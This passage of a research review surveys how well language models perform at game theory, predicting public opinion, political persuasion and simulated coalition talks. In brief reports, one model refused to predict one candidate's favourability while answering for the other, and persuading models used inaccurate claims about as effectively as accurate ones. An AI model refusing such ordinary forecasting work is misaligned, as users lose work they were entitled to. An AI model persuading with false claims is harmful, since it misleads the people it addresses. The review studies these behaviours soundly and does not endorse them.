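In game theory, only the payoffs matter, so the names of the moves should not affect a player's choice. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives an example of two prompts with the same payoffs but very different wording. One offers the choice "Cooperate" or "Defect", and the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for checking such variations before drawing conclusions about behaviour.

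Some behaviour stays the same under these checks. GPT-4 still refused to forgive in almost every version when Akata and colleagues relabelled the moves, changed points to dollars, or described the game as a cooking competition or a shared project. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) retold repeated games as a chief executive's financial decisions, and its main findings did not change.

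Another check is to change the payoffs, since some changes should affect a model's choices and others should not. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their opponent was to them before a prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor made no real difference to their choices, which is correct because it doesn't change the problem. When cooperation brought the other player a larger benefit, models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity, which is also sensible.

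However, a friendlier story can greatly change the models' choices. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared games described as business with the same games described as sharing among friends. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the friends version, even after a deliberate 30% reduction in the estimated sensitivity. The study covers only three models and reconstructs their choices from published figures, so the exact number is uncertain.

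People respond to stories too. In a 2004 experiment, Varda Liberman, Lee Ross and a colleague found that people cooperated about twice as often in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game as when it was called the Wall Street Game. A name can be a reasonable clue about how others will behave, but an aide who describes budget talks to a model as "a deal between friends" has given it no new facts about the other side. If the description changes the model's advice anyway, the aide and the minister probably won't notice.

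### When cooperation is the right answer

The tests also differ in what counts as playing well. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned six classic games into 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The researchers counted how often each of 15 models picked the option with the greatest total benefit to both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma that means cooperating, although in theory a self-interested player should defect in a single round.

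Their stories also include the stag hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. The truce becomes a stag hunt if attacking a party that holds back earns 2 points instead of 5. A then does best by keeping the truce if B is more likely than not to keep it too.

| Model | Chose the better option for both, prisoner's dilemma | Same, stag hunt |
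|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash closely follows self-interest, defecting when that benefits it and cooperating when cooperation can. GPT-5.2's 31% in the stag hunt is harder to defend, because playing safe is wise only for a player who expects the other side not to cooperate. Llama 3.3, by far the weakest of Shadarevian and colleagues' twelve models, came second overall here. A government that wanted skill at card games could choose a very different model from one that wanted restraint in an arms race.

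Greater capability may make cooperation harder. Li and Shirado (2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones in six economic games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to punish those who broke the group's norms. Groups with more reasoning models earned less over repeated rounds. Similarly, a political coalition could end up worse off even if each party had a capable adviser that judged that party's interest correctly.

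### The evidence for transfer

If skill at simple games carries over to politics, models should rank in a similar order on both, and training a model on games should make it better at open-ended strategy. A model's behaviour should also stay the same when the problem is worded differently.

The best evidence on rankings again comes from Shadarevian and colleagues. Their card-game ranking predicted the order of ten models on six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The rank correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and reached 0.95 for the six combined, where 1 would mean an identical order. With ten models, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The ranking might only reflect that newer models are better at everything, so the researchers also controlled for the models' scores on LMArena, the chatbot voting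 site. The correlation was still 0.90, though the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

This is good evidence that a general skill at games exists. But all the games had two players, written rules and a clear score, and the researchers built them with the same software. Rankings can change even between similar tasks. In the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.5 came first when a deal had several terms and eleventh when it had only a price. In Allen and McDonald's business simulation, general benchmark scores did not reliably predict strategy scores.

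*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' bargaining results with their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Six models played 1,737 rounds of haggling over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. A seller won by getting more than 50. The researchers report that models with higher test scores generally bargained better, but they do not give a correlation, and some scores are missing. Among the five models with a published score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the correlation between that score and the win rate is about 0.73 for sellers and 0.48 for buyers. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.73 or stronger about 16% of the time.

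GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are an important exception to the trend. They scored almost the same on MMLU (85.4 and 85.9), but as sellers GPT-4-Turbo won 8% of its games and Gemini won 60%. Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Sellers told to be competitive won 65% of the time, and those told to be altruistic won 15%.

Payne's view that his crisis-game models share the temperaments of their companies' older models is also weak evidence for transfer. With only three models, two rankings will agree by chance one time in six. Descriptions of temperament are also loose, which gives a researcher several ways to find a match.

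Cobben and colleagues provide a rough independent check. In their prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude models cooperated in 75% to 98% of cases, OpenAI models in 44% to 79%, and Gemini models in 9% to 18%. The models' willingness to forgive in the last tournament followed the same order. The crisis game fits this pattern less well, because Claude, the most forgiving player in the tournaments, often took harsher action in the crisis game than it had signalled. Differences between companies' models may persist across versions of the prisoner's dilemma but not carry over to a crisis. A comparison of five companies would be more convincing, since five models would fall in the same order by chance only once in 120 times.

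There is less evidence on whether training models on games improves their political skill. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* trained models to anticipate their counterparts in two word games, one cooperative and one competitive, and their scores on those games improved. This shows that models can learn the games, but testing transfer requires a different task. Researchers could train one copy of a model on games and leave another without that training, then have both advise the same player in the simulated worlds that Li and colleagues used to test advice.

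Overall, the evidence supports transfer between games with clear rules and scores, but there is little evidence of whether skill at them transfers to politics. Models' behaviour stays the same after rewording in some studies but shifts by 31 points in another. This makes it harder to apply game results to politics, because real political problems have no standard wording.

### What open-ended politics adds

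A leader first has to work out which game she is in, because the best move can depend on it. For their stories, Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 match a list of 1,612 AI risks to the classic games. It judged that 604 of them involved several parties acting strategically, and matched each of those to three different games on average. In the truce between the two parties, changing a single payoff from 5 to 2 turns a reason to attack into a good reason to hold back. A leader has to estimate that payoff from polls and her own judgment of how voters punish dirty campaigns. Playing perfectly when given the payoffs doesn't show that a model can estimate them.

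She also has to decide for herself how much being in government later is worth compared with winning seats now. The table assumes that Party A wants as many points as possible in this campaign. If she expects to need Party B as a coalition partner in two years, an attack that wins votes now could be her worst move.

The table has two moves, but she could think of others. She could ask a retired judge to rule on complaints, or propose that both parties publish their advertisements a day early so that the other side can reply. Cobben and colleagues found that changes of this kind improved outcomes by up to 31%, and that mediation worked best. However, the researchers wrote the changes into the stories themselves, so the experiment shows that models respond well to a mediator but not whether they would have thought of asking for one.

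The table also doesn't list everyone who matters. A third party may gain by staying out while the other two attack each other, and one of her own candidates may post an insult that breaks the truce without her approval. The generated card games, by contrast, always have exactly two players, who both follow the rules.

Finally, the rules can change, sometimes because a player changes them. In 1993 New Zealanders voted to adopt a proportional electoral system in place of one that had usually given one of two large parties a majority of seats. After the first election under the new system, in 1996, the governing National Party needed a coalition with New Zealand First, a three-year-old party. Parties now had less use for skill at winning two-party contests and more for skill at sharing power. Software that generates games could easily test a small part of this by changing a rule halfway through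 a match and measuring how many rounds a model takes to adapt.

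## Predicting how the public reacts to messages and policies

The party leader who was thinking of breaking her truce had to guess how voters would punish a dirty campaign. Predictions like this are easier to check than most parts of strategy, because researchers can measure how people react. Suppose her party makes an ad about hospital waiting times. A pollster recruits 4,000 voters, shows the ad to a random half and asks all of them how they would vote. If 43% of the viewers and 41% of the others back the party, the ad's estimated treatment effect is 2 percentage points. Researchers can compare that estimate with a prediction they asked a model to make beforehand, although one test of this size gives only a rough answer.

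Companies already sell predictions of this kind. Esomar, an association for the market research industry, issued guidance in 2025 for buyers of synthetic survey data, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

### Two ways to ask a model

The first method uses simulated respondents, also called silicon samples. The researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 62-year-old retired nurse in a small town who voted for the governing party last time, and asks it to answer a survey question as she would. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of profiles that together match the population, then counts the answers. To predict the effect of an ad, the researcher runs the survey twice, once with the ad in the prompt and once without, and takes the difference.

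The second method is to ask the model for the result directly, for example what percentage of moderate women would choose each answer, or by how many points the ad would raise the party's support.

A third, similar-sounding question is which message seems most persuasive. Asking a model or a focus group this is much less useful because it measures impressions, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) cites research showing that such impressions rarely correlate with the messages' effects.

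### The founding studies

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with theirs. The answers were similar enough that the researchers proposed that models could replace some human samples. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) warned about this approach in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, after they had ChatGPT answer as survey participants and rate various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated people differed too little from one another, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

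Unlike these studies of opinions, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested predictions of treatment effects. It covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate people in each condition. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as for human forecasters. A later version in *Nature*, led by Ashokkumar, found that the correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so contamination is unlikely to explain the result. However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

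Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, tested how well models could directly predict the results of a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the previous generation, was 0.07, which is close to guessing on this experiment.

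Broader tests gave weaker results. *The AI interviewer* reviews a study in which GPT-4 took part in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where an effect differs between groups or conditions. Campaigns that target messages need to predict interactions, such as whether an ad that wins over pensioners will put off students. The same review reports about 78% accuracy for *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 276 economic experiments carried out in everyday settings. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple rule, such as always predicting that the treatment worked, would have been right.

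### Daily predictions in the 2024 presidential race

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a dataset of questions that researchers had put to a range of models almost every day during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The prompt asked each model to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The paper compared these predictions with five polls taken between July and October.

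All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. Guessing 50% every day would have been more accurate than the median model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the study, was one of the two most accurate.

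The predictions for Trump were more accurate and more alike, with the highest and lowest averages less than about 10 points apart. The models were typically 5 to 8 points too low compared with two of the polls and too high compared with the other three. Parikh and colleagues suggest this is because the models had a decade of text about Trump to learn from but little about Harris as a presidential candidate, since she had entered the race only a few months earlier.

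Web access did not correct the error. Models that could search changed their answers more often but leaned the same way as those that could not. Others repeated one answer for days. GPT-4o never changed its prediction for Trump, so a campaign that relied on it could not have seen the effect of a scandal or a successful debate.

Some models refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, made predictions about Trump but refused to make them about Harris. Parikh and colleagues point out that leaving out refusals may bias the comparison towards overconfident models.

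The comparison isn't exact, because the models predicted what voters would say after the election, while pollsters surveyed adults, registered voters or likely voters during the campaign. That difference could explain a gap of a few points but not one of thirty. The bigger limitation is that the study used old models and plain prompts. Newer forecasting systems might follow a candidate's ratings better.

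### The distribution of answers across issues

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The paper divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, making 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, GPT-4o mini answered 20 times as a simulated member of the group and also estimated the group's answers directly.

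The direct estimates matched the real distribution better than the simulated individuals did in 77% of cases, and were closer to the group's average opinion in 73%. The two methods differed most in how much disagreement they showed. Simulated individuals agreed with one another far more than real people do, while the direct estimates showed slightly too much disagreement. The simulated individuals' error on this measure was about ten times as large.

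This can happen even if the model can estimate the percentage correctly. Suppose 60% of moderate white women support a gun law. The best guess for each woman is that she supports it, so 20 best guesses will add up to 100% support. If asked for the percentage, the model can answer 60%. In many of the 1,680 cases, all 20 simulated people gave the same answer. Simulating individuals was more accurate than asking for the percentage only in some groups that were close to unanimous in reality.

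Direct estimates also need only one query per case instead of 20, and their errors were easier to predict. Gong and colleagues fitted an equation to predict the model's accuracy from only the wording of the question, the prompt and the group. The equation explained about half of the variation in the accuracy of direct estimates on questions left out of the fitting. For simulated individuals, its predictions were worse than assuming average accuracy every time. A party could use such an equation to decide which questions need a real poll.

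GPT-4o mini predicted the average opinion of moderates best and was less accurate towards both ends of the political spectrum, especially among conservatives. It seemed to do better on abortion than on most subjects. These patterns may not hold for other models, as Gong and colleagues tested only one. GPT-4o mini's training data also run to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, so they may include some summaries of the results.

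### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A party's simulated voters may match last month's poll and still mispredict the effect of a new ad. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 43%. One model predicts a rise from 50% to 53%, and another predicts a rise from 41% to 47%. The second model's estimates of support are closer to the real ones, but it predicts twice the real effect, while the first model gets the effect exactly right.

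*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Two simple regressions trained on real answers also predicted these outcomes.

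| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for a person's answer | 24 to 26 points | 23 to 24 points |
| Average error for a message's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers but about twice as bad at predicting effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data, though a party with a new kind of message may not have such data.

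Li and Ji then chose between prompts as a campaign would have to, by testing which one best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. The prompt that did best showed the model the answers of similar real people. It made predictions of the messages' effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and raised Claude's error for action from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which told the models to reason from people's values and beliefs to their behaviour, reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations, but it did not consistently do best on the initial test.

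Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people but 0.39 among GPT's simulated people. The prompt that improved predictions of the effects raised the simulated correlation to 0.75. A model that overstates the link between opinion and action would probably also overestimate how many of a party's supporters vote.

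Researchers hope that training can improve simulations. In July 2025, Stanford quoted Anthis, who studies them, as saying that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. But this measures how well the model reproduces answers, and Li and Ji's results are a reason to test its predictions of effects separately.

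### Ranking and size

A model can put messages in the right order and still be badly wrong about how much each one does. Suppose a party has three messages:

| Message | True effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital waiting times | 4 points | 8 points |
| Rail fares | 3 points | 6 points |
| Housing | 1 point | 2 points |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, although every prediction is double the true effect. If the party has to pick one message, it will pick the right one by following the model. But if the hospital message also required a promise that would lose the party 5 points among taxpayers, the model's prediction would imply a net gain of 3 points, when the party would actually lose 1.

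Correlations are therefore of little use for judging whether a policy is worth adopting. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, but the predicted effects were about double the real ones. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Their predictions also correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects.

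If a model always predicted effects twice as large as the real ones, users could halve its predictions. A campaign could find its own correction by asking the model to predict the effects of ads the campaign has already tested on voters. Li and Ji's results suggest that one correction would not work in every case, because the errors varied with the outcome, the prompt and the country.

### What a good ranking is worth

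For choosing between messages, there is a simple formula for the value of a prediction. If a campaign picks the message with the highest predicted effect out of k candidates, and the effects are normally distributed, its expected gain over a randomly chosen message is:

Gain ≈ r × σ × m

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the message with the highest prediction is m standard deviations above the mean prediction. Because the predictions are imperfect, its true effect is on average only r × m standard deviations above the mean true effect, or r × m × σ points. Doubling every prediction doesn't change r, σ or m, so exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't reduce the expected gain.

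m is 0.56 for 2 messages, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50. With 10 messages, r = 0.4 and σ = 1 point, the gain is 0.4 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.6 points. Writing 40 more messages would raise the gain to only 0.9 points.

Real values of σ are available from Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. They analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. The gains below assume ten ads:

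| Contests | Average effect of an ad | σ | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

These were all Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, and they measured voting intentions immediately after people saw the ad. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign, but calculate that choosing a better ad could still decide a close election. In a presidential race, where voters already know the candidates, even perfect predictions would gain only half a point by this measure.

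Putting r = 0.85 into the formula would be a mistake, because that correlation comes from experiments on many different subjects, and telling a strong treatment from a useless one is easier than ranking ten similar ads. Suppose the true effects across a broad collection have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model's predictions equal the true effects plus random errors. A correlation of 0.85 then implies errors with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. With the same errors, the correlation would fall to 0.44 among ads whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and to 0.16 if that standard deviation were 0.5 points. The *Nature* version contains some evidence of this. In 15 very large experiments that each compared many treatments, the model's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled experts.

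Even a weak correlation between predicted and actual effects might beat a consultant's intuition. Political professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group in the study did much better than chance. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues tested general theories that ads work better if they are negative, arouse emotion, offer facts or use testimonials. They found limited evidence at best for any of these theories, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020.

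Campaigns can instead test the ads on voters, but those tests are imprecise too. If a campaign shows each of ten ads to 1,000 people, each result will have a sampling error of about 1.6 points. If the ads' true effects have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 points, the test results would correlate with those effects at only about 0.3. A model whose predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.4 would then choose better than the test, and the campaign would need about 1,900 people per ad to match it. With a σ of 1.5, about 210 people per ad would be enough. Pollsters can reduce these numbers by adjusting for how people voted before. A model would therefore be most useful when ads differ least, but it is also least likely to predict such small differences.

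Using a model alongside tests on people makes more sense than choosing between them. A model could cut 50 drafts to ten, and a test on voters could then pick the best. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. He also warns that the same predictive skill could help someone choose the most harmful anti-vaccine post from a set, even if the model refuses to write one. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when model predictions can make the results of a human experiment more precise without biasing them. In one technique, researchers collect predictions for many people, measure the average error on a smaller group who also take part in the experiment, and subtract that error. If the model predicts an effect of 6 points and overestimates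 it by 3 in the smaller group, the final estimate is 3. This estimate is more precise than one from the human data alone only if the predictions track real differences between people.

### Groups, countries and new events

Simulated respondents can match overall public opinion while misrepresenting who holds which views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) raises this problem with data from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Suppose 50% of voters support a pension reform, including 70% of those under 40 and 35% of those over 40. A simulation in which every age group splits evenly would get the total right, but it would mislead a party that used it to choose which voters to visit.

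Studies differ on which groups models predict worst. Gong and colleagues found larger errors for conservatives, while according to Bickley, the *Nature* study found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. Both results can be true, because Gong and colleagues tested predictions of opinions and the *Nature* study tested predictions of the effects of messages, and the two used different models. To know which groups its model predicts worst, a party would have to test it on its own voters.

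In at least some tests, models are less reliable outside the United States. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 predicted the results of field experiments less accurately when the studies were about gender or took place in non-Western settings. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which applies the method to a national survey in Singapore, found only one earlier study of simulated opinion there, and that study reported greater accuracy for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas.

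Good results in one country, or for one kind of question, may not predict good results elsewhere. In Li and Ji's data, the ten countries where GPT predicted people's answers best and the ten where it predicted effects best shared only three countries. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 62 countries would share one or two on average.

Models can also miss changes in public opinion caused by events after their training data end. Harris's candidacy is the clearest example, and searching the web did not fix the predictions. The 2018 and 2020 ads suggest that what persuades voters can also change between elections, so even a model that had learned perfectly what worked in one campaign might fail in the next.

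Reactions to a policy with no precedent are even harder to predict. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government in Britain announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Government borrowing costs jumped, lenders withdrew mortgage offers, and within a week a YouGov poll put the opposition Labour Party 33 points ahead. If an adviser had described the tax cuts to simulated or even real voters beforehand, their answers would have shown how they felt about paying less tax. To predict the collapse in support, the adviser would have had to foresee the bond market's reaction, then ask voters how they would feel about its effect on their mortgages.

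Researchers could test how well a model predicts public reaction by recording its predictions on the day a government announces a policy, then interviewing the same voters a week, a month and a year later. Comparing those interviews with polls from before the announcement would show whether the model had correctly predicted which way opinion moved and which groups moved first, though it would not separate the policy's effect from that of other events.

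## Campaign and policy tasks

Political advisers predict how voters will react to a policy, but they also choose which themes to stress, which voters to target, when to act and which allies to court, and they help design policies that can get through a parliament. Few studies test language models on these other tasks. There is much more evidence on persuasion, which is simpler to measure and can easily be mistaken for strategy.

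### Chatbots against advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, and concludes that the models outperform campaign advertisements. However, it compared only four of the models directly with an ad, and only on one issue. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted about the policy with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the ad by 13.5.

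A technical fault replaced the minimum wage ad with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study. In that study, an ad raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 9.7 points, or 5.9 once they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The second experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models only with a control group.

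The chatbots also had more room to make their case. In the median conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot wrote 614 words, while a speaker in a one-minute video says about 150. But a campaign can show an ad to people who would never agree to a chat.

Neither figure measures an effect on votes. The American campaign ads described in the previous section moved voting intentions by only about 1 to 2 points on average, so a large shift of opinion on college tuition may change few votes.

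### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had a strong record of persuading others. In three of its four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

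| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

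The models won mostly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The models lost their lead over the coached debaters when limited to human length and speed. Persuaders who made more factual claims moved opinion further, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. A party's opponents and the press would check a chatbot's claims, so one that wins arguments with false claims could do the party more harm than good.

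In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. No effect on donations remained.

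### Who made the strategic choices

In both sets of experiments, the models carried out plans that people had made. The debaters voted on which ten positions everyone would argue. The researchers told the models which side to take and, in the policy conversations, to rely on information, which had worked best in earlier research. Conversation partners were assigned at random.

A tactic that works with one model can backfire with another. In the second advertising experiment, instructing the models to use information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's almost in half, from 20.4 to 11.0. Neither model had to work out for itself whether the tactic would help.

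A campaign can gain more votes by choosing the right issue than by changing more minds. Suppose a party can have a chatbot talk to 10,000 voters about either rail fares or pensions. On rail fares it changes 14% of voters' minds, but only one in 20 of those people then changes their vote, so the party gains 70 votes. On pensions it changes only 5% of minds, but a third of those people change their vote, so the party gains about 167. The experiments measure how many people change their minds. An adviser also has to estimate how many of them would change their vote, and then recommend pensions.

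Timing is another such choice. If most of a conversation's effect disappears within months, a party that spends its money in spring may see little benefit in autumn. The follow-up does not show how fast the effect fell in the first weeks, which a campaign would most need to know.

### Spending a campaign budget

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated two campaigns, each run by a language model, that argued for and against a claim before a small network of people also played by language models. Each side could send the same number of messages, each to one person. They compared sending the messages early, evenly over time and late. Whatever pair of schedules the campaigns used, at least one side would have done better by switching, so the best schedule depended on the opponent's.

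This is a realistic problem, but the models did not have to solve it, because the researchers fixed each schedule before the run and picked the recipients at random. The models only wrote the messages, and they sometimes did not argue for their assigned side, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. The simulated people also changed their views when nobody campaigned, and on some claims this drift made up a sizeable part of the apparent effect of a campaign. A test of judgment would let the model divide the money itself, and compare its performance with that of an experienced campaign manager and a simple rule, such as spending the same amount every week.

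### Simulated coalition talks

Studies of coalition talks come closer to the work of a political adviser. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) re-created the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. N-VA, the largest party, formed the real government with CD&V and Open Vld. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3, an open model, on each party's manifesto until it defended the party's line, and let it look up passages during the talks. Another copy of N-VA's model acted as formateur, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. The simulated parties negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds, and the researchers ran the process three times.

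A different model then compared 2,629 provisions with the real agreement. It found that 9.9% were fully present, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were missing. Education had the highest share fully present, at 23.2%, and finance had one of the lowest, at 1.1%. About 22% of the provisions had no basis in any manifesto or opening position, including an invented target of 1.15% of national income for education. Some provisions reversed the real ones. One made a means test for social housing voluntary, while the real agreement made it compulsory.

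The 46% rate of full or partial matches should be compared with what a much simpler method would achieve, and an older dataset gives a rough idea of that. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check each sentence of 12 European parties' manifestos against the coalition agreements those parties later signed. About 59% of the sentences appeared at least in part. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the countries, graders and units of text all differ. But a program that copied the manifestos without any negotiation might match reality as well as the simulation did.

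Moghimifar and colleagues also tested whether negotiating helps. Agents running on GPT-3.5 bargained over each manifesto statement for up to three rounds, and the researchers scored how well the outcome predicted whether the statement reached the real agreement. They then had GPT-3.5 predict this without negotiating. The negotiating agents did better for 7 of the 12 parties, but a result at least that good would occur 39% of the time by chance. Their average score was less than one point higher on a 100-point scale, even though they had the advantage of feedback on how close they were to the real agreement. The models are old, and GPT-4 produced the reference answers, which no human checked.

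Both studies score results by how closely they match what happened, so advice that won a party more than it got in reality would score lower. The simulations also left out much of what parties negotiate over, including who gets which ministry. Neither study included human negotiators for comparison.

In early tests for the Flemish study, a model acting as formateur without the party training favoured the moderate parties, even though the researchers had given it figures for each party's voting power. A chatbot used to broker such talks may therefore draft biased agreements even if it sounds neutral.

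### Laws that can pass

*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models can design a policy that can pass. It uses 2,225 records of European Parliament deliberations from 2009 to 2022 to set tasks in which a model must draft a resolution that parties with different positions could accept, under varying decision rules. This is close to what a legislative aide does. However, another model judges the drafts, and its approval is weaker evidence than votes from members who answer to constituents. Van Mulders and colleagues report that models tested on the benchmark also lean towards the positions of dominant parties, so a small party that asked such a model for a compromise might get one that gave away too much.

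Other work predicts or imitates legislators. Van Mulders and colleagues cite a system that forecast individual legislators' votes with 91.8% accuracy. Predicting votes is part of an aide's job, but where most members follow their party, someone who knew only each party's position could also score high. In *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024), models played members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and experts rated the discussions for believability, which does not measure how well the simulated senators make deals.

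A policy can also pass and then fail to work. To test whether a model can design policies that do both, researchers could give it and a group of specialists the same budget and the same distribution of seats in parliament. Other specialists, without knowing who wrote each plan, could then score separately whether it would pass and whether it would work. These judges might still be wrong, but separate scores would at least reveal a model that wrote policies likely to pass but unlikely to work.

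### What consultants report

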